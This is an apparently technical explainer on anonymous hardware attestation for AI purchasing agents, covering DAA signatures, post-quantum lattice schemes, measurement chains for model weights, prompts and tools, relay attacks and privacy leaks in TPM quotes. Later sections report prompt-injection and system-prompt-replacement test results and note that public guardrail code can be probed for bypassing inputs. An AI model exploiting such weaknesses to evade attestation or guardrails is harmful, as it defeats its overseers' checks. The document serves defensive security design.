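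One signature per window would be too strict for a supplier that accepts, say, 20 enquiries a day. The supplier could instead allow 20 basenames each day, numbered 1 to 20, and refuse any pseudonym it has already seen under the same number. The agent could then make at most 20 enquiries a day, and the supplier could not link them. The agent should use the numbers in random order, since the supplier could otherwise infer from a 17 that the agent had already made 16 enquiries.

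Not every standard permits this choice. According to Akama and colleagues, the FIDO specification forbids basenames, because it aims for full anonymity.

### What the signature guarantees

Cryptographers judge a DAA scheme mainly by three properties, which Camenisch and colleagues define as follows.

**Unforgeability** limits an attacker who controls n enrolled TPMs to n mutually unlinkable signatures under one basename, provided the issuer is honest. A dishonest buyer with three compromised TPMs could therefore pose as at most three customers in a day. If every signature uses a fresh basename, the supplier cannot count machines and learns only that each signature came from some enrolled TPM.

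**Anonymity** means that an attacker who sees two signatures under different basenames cannot tell whether they came from one honest machine or two. This must hold even if the attacker is the issuer.

**Non-frameability** requires that nobody, not even a dishonest issuer, can make a signature that links to an honest machine's signature unless that machine signed the message. Without it, a competitor could use up the furniture firm's daily allowance, or get the firm banned, by misbehaving under its pseudonym.

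The properties that hold depend on who is dishonest. The table describes the scheme by Camenisch and colleagues in which the host adds its own secret. The last three rows apply only to the affected machine.

| Corrupt party | Unforgeability | Anonymity | Non-frameability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Lost, since it can certify secrets that no TPM holds | Kept | Kept |
| Host only | Partly kept: the TPM must approve each message, but the host chooses the basename | Lost | Partly kept, for the same reason |
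| TPM only | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| TPM and host | At most one pseudonym per basename | Lost | Lost |

In earlier schemes, a dishonest TPM was enough to destroy anonymity. Camenisch and colleagues point out that this contradicts the purpose of DAA, which was to let people attest anonymously without having to trust the hardware. In their scheme, a dishonest TPM can still slightly influence which signatures appear by not completing certain ones, but the host would notice the failures.

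A dishonest host can always give away the machine's identity in new messages. Malicious software can also identify the machine behind signatures made before it arrived. If it takes over the host in June, it can have the TPM sign again under the supplier's basename and compare the new pseudonym with the supplier's records from May. Camenisch and colleagues show that signatures made without a basename can remain anonymous even then, if the TPM has their revised commands. Other people control part of the furniture firm's rented host, so the firm has reason to omit the basename where a supplier allows it. A fresh basename would not give the same protection, because the software could have the TPM sign under it again.

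### How long signing takes

In *Direct Anonymous Attestation in the Wild* (2019), Casey, Chen and colleagues tested DAA for messages between vehicles. They connected an Infineon TPM 2.0 development module to a Raspberry Pi 3B and used a NexCom in-vehicle computer for other operations. Enrolment took 820 milliseconds, excluding the issuer's time. Creating a new key and certifying it with DAA took 420 milliseconds, and checking the certification took 200 milliseconds.

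The vehicle then signed its messages with the newly certified key, using ECDSA, an ordinary signature algorithm. Each signature took about 80 milliseconds to make and 10 to check. This would also suit an agent that exchanges many messages with one supplier, because the agent needs only one anonymous signature at the start. The supplier can link everything signed with the same key, so the agent should create a new key for each conversation it wants to keep separate.

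Akama and colleagues measured signing time using the STMicroelectronics TPM in a Lenovo ThinkPad A285 laptop. Over 20 runs, the cryptography averaged 236 milliseconds, and looking up and recording the time window added another 7. A server with AMD EPYC processors verified a signature in 73.7 milliseconds on one core, or about 13 signatures a second. Verification took 141 milliseconds when the server had to check the signature against 50 leaked keys.

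Among other devices, a USB security token took almost 2.8 seconds to sign, while a Google Pixel 6a phone took 23 milliseconds. The phone was fast because its main processor did the calculation, which briefly exposed the secret key in ordinary memory.

At the laptop's speed, an agent approaching 50 suppliers in a morning would need about 12 seconds of TPM time in total. The signature is also small at 261 bytes, although Akama and colleagues' text encoding increased it to 660.

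These figures make DAA look somewhat better than it is. The laptop's TPM supported only one pairing curve, a 256-bit curve that researchers now consider too weak. Akama and colleagues recommend a 638-bit curve, which would need more computation. Casey and colleagues found that the TPMs of their time did not implement it. They also had to support several TPM firmware versions that produced different kinds of DAA signature.

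### What a quantum computer could do to old signatures

The RSA version of DAA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and the pairing-based versions rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do both efficiently and then forge new signatures. Verifiers could prevent that by abandoning the old schemes in time, but this would not protect the anonymity of signatures that somebody had already stored.

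To break anonymity in the small example, an attacker starts with the supplier's record of the pseudonym K = 2 and the basename, which gives J = 3. The attacker tries successive powers of 3 until 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 2, so the secret is 7. The other website's basename gives J = 4, and 4⁷ leaves a remainder of 8. If that website has a record of the pseudonym 8, the attacker knows that the same machine visited both. In a real group, trying every exponent would take far too long, but a quantum computer could find the secret without doing so.

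With the secret, the attacker can calculate the machine's pseudonym for every basename it ever used. Akama and colleagues describe the same consequence of stealing a key from a device. Theft requires access to the device, but an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms needs only one stored signature.

Fresh basenames don't prevent this attack. In the LRSW scheme, every signature contains S and W = Sᵗˢᵏ, which reveal the secret just as J and K do. The host's additional secret doesn't help either, because the attacker recovers the sum of the two secrets, which determines the pseudonyms. An attacker who also has the issuer's enrolment records can use the sum to identify the machine by its endorsement key.

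How much this matters depends on how long the information stays sensitive. The furniture firm probably won't mind if someone learns in fifteen years that it asked about hinges, but a newspaper or law firm whose agent makes confidential enquiries might mind a great deal. Suppliers can reduce the risk by deleting signatures after checking them, but their customers cannot confirm the deletion.

### Post-quantum DAA from lattices

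Most proposals for quantum-resistant DAA use lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A typical lattice problem is learning with errors (LWE), in which the solver must recover a secret vector z from a matrix M and a vector b = M·z + e, where the entries of e are small random errors. Ordinary algebra would quickly recover z if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient general method that works with them, even on a quantum computer.

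Practical schemes usually use structured lattices, in which a few polynomials determine the whole matrix. This structure makes keys and signatures much smaller, but gives attackers a regular pattern to exploit. Module lattices are the structured kind most relevant here.

*A Framework for Efficient Lattice based DAA* (Chen, El Kassem and colleagues, 2019) reduced the signature to around 2 megabytes, at least a hundred times smaller than in earlier post-quantum schemes. *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Chen, Hough and El Kassem, 2024) reduced it to 37.7 kilobytes, with a TPM key of 0.77 kilobytes. The 2024 scheme is designed for 128-bit security and allows about a trillion machines to enrol.

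Its pseudonym resembles the earlier one, with noisy equations in place of exponents:

pseudonym = D · e₁ + e′

Here D is a matrix that the TPM derives by hashing the basename, e₁ is part of the TPM's secret key, and e′ is a small error. The TPM computes e′ from the basename and another part of its key, so it always produces the same pseudonym for the same basename. The linking algorithm also matches pseudonyms that are very close but not identical, so a cheat can't avoid detection by changing the error.

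The TPM and host again construct the proof together. To save work, Chen and colleagues' protocol hides the TPM's secrets from the host but not the host's credential from the TPM. The TPM and host still have to exchange messages over several rounds, and must repeat a round whenever an answer would reveal something about the secret. Currently, a TPM needs to handle only a commit, a hash and a sign command.

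Chen and colleagues describe their scheme as the first truly practical candidate for post-quantum DAA. That is reasonable in terms of size, since a website could easily handle 38 kilobytes. But 38 kilobytes is still more than 140 times the 261 bytes that Akama and colleagues measured, and Chen and colleagues say the usual increase for post-quantum schemes is 25 to 30 times. They have not implemented their scheme, and they say its speed is hard to estimate because current TPM commands are designed for the older mathematics.

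*Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) addresses a harder version of the problem. Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel's variant of DAA, lets a verifier ban a machine by listing one of its signatures. Every later signer must then prove that it made none of the signatures on the list. Jeudy and Sanders report a signature size of about 118 kilobytes without this proof, about 170 kilobytes with ten banned signatures, and 5.3 megabytes with a thousand. An earlier lattice version of EPID needed about 850 megabytes and took hundreds of seconds to sign or verify. Jeudy and Sanders have not implemented their scheme either.

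DAA schemes can also avoid lattices. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proposed one whose credential is a slightly modified version of SPHINCS+, a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions. The drawback is that proofs about hashes are large and slow to generate. Jeudy and Sanders report that, with a thousand banned signatures, a recent hash-based EPID scheme takes nearly 90 seconds to generate an 11.8-megabyte signature.

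### Does Anthropic's lattice algorithm affect these schemes?

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking certain problems on module lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who had received the results in advance, the algorithm applies to "some versions of Ring- and Module-LWE".

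The algorithm attacks a family of problems that includes module LWE, one of four assumptions behind the lattice DAA scheme by Chen and colleagues. The other three are module SIS (finding short solutions to linear equations), module NTRU, and ISIS_f, a newer relative of SIS. These also concern structured lattices, but it is unclear from CIRG's description whether the algorithm extends to them. The same uncertainty applies to Jeudy and Sanders's scheme, which relies on LWE, SIS and NTRU over structured lattices.

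The attack is not currently practical. CIRG found that, against the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it needs a quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Ryan (2026) agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sees no real-world risk to today's security.

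These assurances may not apply to DAA, because Chen and colleagues use a 32-bit modulus, compared with 12 bits in ML-KEM and 23 in ML-DSA, and the modulus affects how hard the problem is. Someone would have to estimate how much computation the new algorithm would need for their parameters. CIRG also expects the attack to improve soon. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this, together with Anthropic's other results, as evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. An unstructured version of DAA would be more cautious, but its signatures would be larger.

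If the attack became practical, it would threaten anonymity first. Each pseudonym in the scheme by Chen and colleagues is a module-LWE problem with e₁ as the solution. An attacker who solved this problem for one stored pseudonym could very closely approximate the machine's other pseudonyms and link its old signatures, as with discrete logarithms.

This also complicates CIRG's recommendation to combine schemes based on different mathematics. If a machine signed every quote with both an elliptic-curve and a lattice scheme, an attacker would have to break both to forge an attestation. But each signature would carry its own evidence of the machine's secret, so breaking either scheme would let an attacker link the machine's past visits. Using elliptic curves alone is no safer, because a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack requires,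 according to CIRG.

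## Proving which model the agent runs

A valid DAA signature shows the supplier that some enrolled machine signed a quote. To establish that the machine runs the approved model, the supplier must also check the measurements in the quote and be able to trust the software that made them.

Security hardware can protect and sign a list of hashes, but to identify a language model, a program has to open the weight files and hash them. The agent program does this, so the chain of measurements that begins at boot has to continue up to it.

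### From boot code to the live connection

| Link | What the measurement covers | What makes the measurement | What a verifier wrongly concludes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Firmware and bootloader | The machine's first program, or the processor when it launches a confidential virtual machine | The later measurements are accurate |
| Operating system | Kernel, start-up settings and security policy | The bootloader | Nothing else on the machine can alter the agent program |
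| Agent program | The executable and its libraries | The operating system | The model's output reaches the supplier unaltered |
| Model | Weights, tokenizer and any adapters | The agent program | The program has loaded the model it names |
| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions | The agent program | The approved model has approved instructions |
| Tools | The list of tools, and the code of those that run locally | The agent program | The agent can take only actions that someone has vetted |
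| Session key | A value from the agent's connection to the supplier | The agent program | The evidence describes the agent on the line |

The tokenizer converts text into the numbers the model reads, and an adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behavior. Changing either can change the output even if the main weights stay the same.

The last four measurements come from the agent program. It can extend them into a TPM register or put them in the quote's field for caller-supplied data. For the purchasing agent, that field might hold:

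H(nonce ‖ H(weights) ‖ H(tokenizer) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(tools) ‖ session value)

The agent sends the separate hashes with the quote so that the supplier can recompute the combined hash. But the hardware signs whatever the program puts in this field, and a malicious program could copy the approved model's published hash without loading the model. The supplier therefore has to recognise the program from the program's own measurement and know that this program hashes the weights it loads.

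*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) shows how the middle of the chain can work on Linux. Secure Boot checks the signatures on the bootloader and kernel. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture then hashes other programs as they load and records the hashes in the TPM. *PRA-TLS* also measures the security policy that decides which program may request a quote, because otherwise a different program could request one.

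The main concern is an agent that is only partly inside the protected area. Intel's SGX protects only a section of a program, called an enclave. If a tampered program calls a genuine enclave, the enclave's evidence is still valid. For example, if a furniture firm put only the model in an enclave, a tampered agent program could rewrite the model's answers before sending them to a supplier. A confidential virtual machine avoids this problem because it can hold the whole agent. Even then, the approved program must not forward arbitrary text from outside, or a tampered agent elsewhere could send its messages through the approved one.

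Tools are easy to overlook because an agent can add them while running. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that even an agent with valid hardware evidence can do this silently. The measured program should therefore refuse tools that are not on its list, or produce a new quote when the list changes.

A hash of the system prompt is useful only if somebody has approved that prompt, and a prompt that only the furniture firm uses would identify the firm. When attackers replaced the system prompt in tests of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, the models refused to comply only 27% of the time, while checking the prompt's hash stopped every attempt. But in ATI's released software, the calling agent's host writes the report that the other organisation checks, so a compromised host could report the approved prompt while using another.

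### Weights loaded inside the attested machine

The simplest arrangement is to load the weights into the machine's protected memory and run the model on its processor. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, used an SGX enclave to sign statements connecting a model's input and output to the model that produced them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied a similar idea to a language model and added evidence about how the model had performed in tests. Their protocol has three stages:

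1. If the model needs compressing, protected software compresses it, hashes both versions, and publishes signed evidence that one came from the other.
2. Protected software loads the model together with an auditor's test code and data. It runs the tests and publishes signed evidence that connects the hashes to the score.
3. A user sends a prompt to a protected machine that has checked its model against the published evidence. The reply comes with a signed statement covering the model, prompt, reply and score.

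The compression stage would help a supplier that keeps a list of approved models. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 changes the model file's hash, so a supplier that had approved only the original would reject the compressed version. The published evidence lets the supplier trace the compressed version to the original.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These are isolated virtual machines without GPU access, so the model ran on four CPU cores. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on a GPU. At that speed, the purchasing agent would take almost three minutes to write a 300-token message.

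Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the figure at 21.7 times, which matches the ratio for the processor without an enclave. They expect a GPU with its own protected mode could reduce the overhead to about five times. Their published protocols leave out replay prevention and key rotation, which they say a real system would need.

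### A model spread over processors and GPUs

When the model runs on a GPU, a quote that covers only the CPU side doesn't prove to a supplier that the hashed weights produced the reply. The host could have altered the weights on their way to an ordinary GPU, or the results on their way back.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to prove which model is running on a machine with an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The GPU signs a token describing its firmware and settings and sets up an encrypted session with the virtual machine. The evidence covers both the token and the session. For each request, a measured program hashes the weights, tokenizer, question and answer, and puts the hashes into the virtual machine's attestation quote.

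Most of the extra time went on hashing the weights. Llama-3.1-8B takes up 15 gigabytes, and hashing it took about 27 seconds. The total time for a single question rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. A session of 50 questions rose only from 227 to 256 seconds, because the program hashed the weights once. Producing the signed evidence took less than a second in both cases. A firm that starts a new machine every morning would lose about half a minute a day with a model of this size.

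The design assumes that the weights fit in one GPU's memory, which was 94 gigabytes in the prototype. That is enough for roughly 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each, with room left for working data. A larger model needs several GPUs, and the supplier would need evidence about each GPU and the connections between them. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation of confidential hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest compressing the model, but the supplier must then accept the compressed version's hash.

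An automated prover also checked the protocol, treating the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit. The threat model excludes physical attacks, such as swapping the GPU, and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that combines measurements of an agent's code, model, adapters, prompts and tools into one attested identity. Omega runs on AMD SEV-SNP and an H100. Starting a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega runs many agents inside one virtual machine. It measures the shared platform once and adds a short report for the parts that differ between agents. The agents run at a lower hardware privilege level than the measuring software, so they cannot alter that software.

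If all the agents on a shared machine used one DAA secret, a supplier would see two firms' agents under the same pseudonym, and one firm could use up the other's daily allowance. To prevent this, the platform would have to give each deployer a separate secret.

### An agent that calls a hosted model

Many agents send each prompt to a company that hosts the model, and the agent's own machine holds only the code that makes the call. Attesting that machine proves which code is running there, including which web address it calls and which model it requests, but not which weights the company used to answer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) likewise places external services and tools outside the trusted boundary, and distinguishes protecting a single model call from protecting a whole agent.

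*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* reports a test of an arrangement of this kind. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions against safety rules. The prototype ran an open-source guardrail and the OpenClaw agent in a Nitro Enclave, and called GPT-5.1 over the internet. At startup, the enclave measured the guardrail program, which then loaded the agent as private data. Each reply came with a signed hash of the question and answer.

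The evidence therefore shows that the named guardrail program handled the reply, but it does not cover the agent's prompt or GPT-5.1's weights. One of the two guardrails called its own safety model, Llama Guard 3, through an outside service, so the evidence does not cover that model's weights either. The program can refuse to connect unless the service presents an expected certificate. This check shows that the call reached the right company, but the user still has to trust the company to run the model it names.

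Running in the enclave increased response and guardrail times by 25% to 38%, and signing the evidence added about 100 milliseconds. The enclave needed a larger rented machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about 18.5 times as much. In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed evidence and all 100 changes to the reply.

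One way to learn more about a hosted model is for the hosting company to attest its own machine, as Alibaba's confidential model service does. The purchasing agent would check that evidence before sending a prompt, and the supplier would know from the agent's measured code that it had done so. This reduces the problem to the previous case, but only if the hosting company offers such evidence.

Otherwise, a verifier can rerun the named model on the recorded inputs and compare the outputs, as *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes for hosted services. The verifier must see those inputs, which for the furniture firm might include its maximum price. The outputs may also differ even if the agent ran the named model. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains that models often choose words partly at random, and that parallel hardware can add numbers in a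 different order and round them differently. Exact comparison therefore requires the same random state and numerical set-up.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* also describes a cryptographic alternative, in which the hosting company sends a short proof that it ran the whole model correctly. The verifier doesn't have to rerun the model or trust any hardware. But Schnabl and colleagues describe one existing such system as orders of magnitude slower than hardware attestation.

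### Replay, and evidence about a single order

A fresh nonce prevents an operator from reusing an old quote, but it does not connect the quote to a particular action. If the furniture firm later disputes an order, the supplier may want evidence of what the agent sent and which model was loaded at the time.

Sokolov combines a TPM quote with an "action evidence package", a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what happened. The design hashes the recorded outcome together with the verifier's nonce and includes the result in the quote. One TPM register holds a measurement of the model. Sokolov tried four cases:

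- With the expected register values and a fresh nonce, the verifier accepted the evidence.
- After a change to the model measurement, the signature was valid but the register no longer matched, so the verifier marked the evidence as contested.
- When an old quote arrived in answer to a new nonce, the verifier marked it as expired.
- When a forged outcome accompanied a genuine quote, the verifier rejected the combination.

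The experiment shows that the checks work together as designed. It used a simulated TPM, an artificial action record and a simplified verifier, and the model measurement was a made-up value instead of the hash of a real model file, so the experiment gives no evidence about real hardware or about how hard it is to measure a model in practice.

### Relay from another machine

Even a fresh quote can come from an honest machine while a tampered agent holds the connection. An anonymous quote has no serial number to rule this out, so it must contain something specific to the live connection.

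In the current version of TLS, the protocol used for web connections, the agent normally picks a secret number x and sends the public value X = gˣ, while the supplier picks y and sends Y = gʸ. Both can then compute gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who sees only X and Y cannot. The agent and supplier derive the keys that encrypt the connection from this shared value.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, put a hash of this public value into the quote. Their main design attests the server, but they also describe a version in which both ends attest, which would suit an agent calling a supplier. The agent's quote contains:

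H(client label, group, X)

Here the label says which end of the connection the value belongs to, and the group is the one in which the two sides calculate. An attempted relay would go as follows:

1. The tampered agent connects to the supplier and sends its own public value, X₁.
2. It asks the honest machine for a quote. That machine's software quotes only values from its own active connections, so its quote contains X₂.
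3. The supplier hashes the X₁ it received, finds that the result does not match the quote, and rejects the connection.

The tampered agent could send X₂ to the supplier instead, but it does not have the matching secret, so it could only pass encrypted messages along without being able to read or change them. The supplier should also withhold its prices until it has checked the quote.

Some ways of tying a quote to a connection are weaker than this. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven methods that attest during the TLS handshake. Using an automated prover, they found that all seven allowed relay attacks. One of the methods combines a nonce with the server's public key, much like the simple method suggested earlier for anonymous attestation. The attacker in their analysis can obtain the private key tied to the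 evidence and use it on another machine.

Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could get that key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, the key could leak only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues think that weak random numbers could also expose it, and cite a fault that made some AMD processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success. One of the vulnerabilities received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and the finding led the company Privasys to move two of its deployed implementations to a different method in September 2026.

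Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting immediately after the connection is set up, and argue that the quote must depend on a secret shared by both ends. Gu and colleagues' method is not among the seven methods and does not include such a secret. Its security proof covers an attacker who has stolen the server's long-term certificate key, but assumes that each connection's secret number stays inside the protected machine. Sardar and colleagues analysed only server attestation, so they have not proved their attacks or their proposed fix for an agent that attests as the client.

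All these bindings work without naming the machine, so they are compatible with DAA. A related attack, called "diversion", is harder to prevent anonymously. The attacker steers a connection to a different machine with identical measurements, perhaps one they can physically tamper with. *TEE Anchor* prevents this by proving which organisation the machine belongs to. Naming the furniture firm would defeat the purpose of anonymous attestation, but the proof would reveal less if it named only the firm's cloud company.

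### Changes made after measurement

A measurement describes a file as it was when the software hashed it, and the file may change before the software uses it. If the agent program hashes the weights on disk and then reads them again to load the model, a host that controls the disk can supply the approved file for the first read and an altered file for the second. Chantasantitam and colleagues avoid this by measuring data after loading it into protected memory. When a dataset is too large for memory, their program hashes each record while reading it.

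The program can also change while it runs. Sasaki and colleagues have a separate program hash the application's code again whenever it calls the enclave. Their method still assumes that nobody has altered the operating system's kernel since the system started. They also describe earlier research on Keylime, which continuously checks Linux machines in a similar way. The researchers found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection, and showed that unexpected software updates could make an uncompromised machine fail the check.

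A supplier also must decide how long a successful check stays valid. In the design by Gu and colleagues, the original decision covers every request on an accepted connection, even if TLS later changes its encryption keys. An agent might pass the check when it asks for a price in the morning, then load a different adapter before it orders in the afternoon. The supplier could ask for a new attestation quote before accepting the order. At the speed Akama and colleagues measured on a laptop, the extra DAA signature would take about a quarter of a second. It would reveal little more about the agent's identity, since the supplier can already link everything on one connection.

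A new quote reveals a change to the agent only if something has measured that change. If an attacker exploits a flaw and alters the agent's memory, the registers may still contain the approved values from start-up. Bodea and colleagues assume that validated components behave as measured, and state that Omega does not defend against later compromise.

### Two proposals for agent credentials

*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes a standard message format for proving an agent's model and policy. It is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The supplier sends a nonce and, optionally, its policy requirements. The agent replies with either ordinary hardware evidence or a zero-knowledge proof, and the verifier returns success, failure or "indeterminate". The draft recommends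 rejecting evidence more than 300 seconds old and includes an error code for a model hash not on the approved list.

The early prototype generated a proof in about 187 milliseconds and verified it in less than 5, and the proof was smaller than 300 bytes. These figures are promising, but the draft does not specify what the proof must show. It gives the example of proving that the hash of the agent's configuration matches an enrolled value. This is much easier than proving that a model computed a particular answer, but the supplier still needs evidence that the machine is using that configuration.

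Damodaran also says that PTV does not detect whether the weights have been replaced or fine-tuned after enrolment. A supplier would therefore need a separate, current measurement of the weights. PTV also does not provide anonymity by itself. Every response contains an "attester_id" field, and if the agent always puts the same value there, suppliers can match their records even if a DAA signature hides the machine.

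*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) focuses on protecting the agent's keys. It adapts passkeys, the hardware-held keys people use to log in to websites, so that software can use them without a person confirming each use. A separate program holds a different key for each service. The software that runs the agent, not the language model, identifies the connected website to this program. If hostile text causes the model to contact a fake supplier, the model cannot use the real supplier's key there.

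A person also signs a "mandate" that limits which services and actions the agent may use a key for, and for how long. Some actions, such as publishing software, can require fresh approval from that person. The service receives one of four assurance levels, ranging from keys held in ordinary software to keys in protected hardware that also isolates the agent's code. None of these levels depends on which model the agent runs, so even the highest would not meet the furniture supplier's condition.

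Separate login keys prevent suppliers from matching agents by key, but Ganesan acknowledges that the hardware attestation can still link them. Sending only the assurance level helps somewhat, and Ganesan leaves DAA or another anonymous credential to future work. DAA alone would not hide the furniture firm, because each service links the agent's key to a person's account when the agent registers. Ganesan has not built the full design and reports no measurements.

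### From an approved model to safe behaviour

A supplier might reasonably expect an approved model to behave better than an unknown one, and ATI's experiments partly support this. Overall, the five models tested stopped about half of prompt-injection attacks on their own. These attacks hide hostile instructions in data that the agent reads. Two of the models stopped none, while another stopped 93%. A supplier that knows which model an agent uses can therefore tell a lot about how easily someone could hijack it.

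Verifying the model does not make it more resistant to prompt injection. ATI's checks caught every attempt to replace the approved model, compared with none when the checks were off. But with all its blocking checks on, 52% of prompt-injection attacks were stopped, compared with 51% without them. Damodaran warns that when an agent's behaviour has changed, a valid attestation falsely signals that it has not. Similarly, Sardar and colleagues say that evidence about an agent's technical state does not show that anyone can still control it.

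A test score attached to the model gives the supplier more information, but only about the conditions of the test. Schnabl and colleagues measured general knowledge, summarisation and responses to toxic prompts. None of these tests shows whether the model would place an absurd order after reading a misleading product page. A score for one version of a model also may not apply to another. In their tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and the 16-bit version answered 58.9%.

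Similarly, proving that a guardrail ran does not prove that the agent's output is safe. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, Llama Guard 3 identified 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of its warnings were correct. The guardrail's code must be public for users to recognise its measurement, so a dishonest operator can study the code and look for inputs that get past the guardrail.

The supplier can rely more on limits that the agent program enforces regardless of the model's output. For example, an approved program could refuse to order more than 5,000 hinges or send more than 20 enquiries a day. The supplier can check this code before approving the program's measurement. Such rules need careful design. In ATI's tests, a rule against changing another organisation's records raised the share of unauthorised changes stopped from 16% to 71%. It missed the rest because it applied only when the agent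 used one particular database command.

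## Keeping the software evidence from identifying the deployer

To prove which model it runs, the purchasing agent sends the supplier a set of measurements, and these can identify the firm even though the DAA signature on them does not. If the furniture firm has fine-tuned its model (trained it further) on its own past orders, nobody else has those weights, so their hash identifies the firm's agent like a serial number.

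### What the evidence gives away

A custom virtual-machine image has the same effect as fine-tuned weights. On Linux, the event log can reveal even more, because each entry contains a file's path as well as its hash, as Imamura explains in *Attestable Audit* (2026). A path containing the firm's name would identify the firm. Machines with identical files can still have different register values if they loaded the files in different orders. Ten programs that start at about the same time can load in more than 3.6 million orders. The order may change at the next restart, but until then it can link a machine's visits.

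The hash of a private system prompt also identifies the firm, although it does not reveal the text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* uses measurements to keep text hidden in this way, so that an auditor can check which scoring rubric a funding agency used without applicants learning how to write for it. But a hash protects only text that nobody can guess. If a supplier knows the firm's whole prompt except for a maximum hinge price between £0.01 and £10.00, it can hash all 1,000 possible prompts and see which one matches.

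The TPM adds information about itself to every quote. TCG's specification hides only some of this when the signing key is a DAA key.

| Value in a TPM quote | What it could reveal | What the TPM does with a DAA key |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the signing key | The exact key | Leaves it blank |
| Reset and restart counters | The machine's history of restarts | Adds a secret offset |
| TPM firmware version | Which firmware the TPM runs | Adds a secret offset |
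| Clock | Roughly how long the TPM has run since its owner last cleared it | Nothing |
| Register values | The exact software and its loading order | Nothing |
| Caller-supplied data | The model, prompt and tools | Hashes it into the signature, but the supplier still needs it |

If the cloud company adds a statement of the region where the machine runs, the TPM cannot hide that either.

The secret offset stays constant for the life of a key. This does no harm with an ordinary key, because the public key already links its quotes, but with a DAA key the offset creates a link that would not otherwise exist. Adding a secret 64-bit offset to the 64-bit firmware field turns a version that thousands of machines share into a number that is almost certainly unique to one machine, and the machine sends that number to every supplier until its firmware changes.

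Making a new DAA key may not help. In sample code from Trusted Computing Group (2014), the TPM blanks the key's name before calculating the offset, so all DAA keys on one TPM that use the same hash function get the same offset. Keys in the TPM's "endorsement hierarchy" get no offset, so they would report the shared firmware version but also the true reset counters.

The clock causes a similar problem because it counts in milliseconds. If it is 41 days and 3.408 seconds behind real time when the agent calls one supplier, and almost exactly as far behind when the agent calls another an hour later, both calls probably came from the same machine. Software can move the clock forward, so every firm could set its TPM to the correct time. But TCG requires the clock's speed to be accurate only to within 15%, so the clocks could soon differ again.

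These rules come from the 2019 revision of the specification, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a newer version from March 2026. A firm that relies on DAA should examine the quotes its TPM produces. The firm cannot delete the revealing fields, because the supplier needs the complete signed data to check the signature.

### Counting the machines that fit

Suppose an issuer has enrolled 60,000 machines. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 60,000 = 15.9 bits of information, or about 16 yes-or-no questions. Each fact in the evidence answers some of those questions:

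| What the supplier learns | Machines that fit | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|
| An enrolled machine signed | 60,000 | 15.9 |
| It has a particular processor and firmware level, shared by a quarter of them | 15,000 | 13.9 |
| It runs a particular agent image, shared by one in a hundred of those | 150 | 7.2 |
| It runs the firm's fine-tuned model | 1 | 0 |

If the agent proves only that its image and model are on the approved list, the supplier no longer learns the last two facts. The anonymity set returns to 15,000 if all those machines run approved software, but is 9,000 if only 9,000 do. Also disclosing the cloud region would reduce the set from 15,000 to 750 if the machines were spread evenly over 20 regions.

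The count overstates the protection when some machines are more likely than others to have made the call. For example, a hinge supplier can guess that few of its enquiries come from hospitals. The calculation also assumes that the supplier does not see the TPM's clock or its disguised firmware number, either of which could link the agent's visits.

### Running what other firms run

The firm could use a published image and an unmodified model that many others also use. If 6,000 of the 15,000 machines run the same image, and half of those run the same model, a machine that discloses both hashes could be any of 3,000. The firm has to trust the publisher for both the image and its updates, and install updates promptly, because if it waits a month it may be the only one still on the old version.

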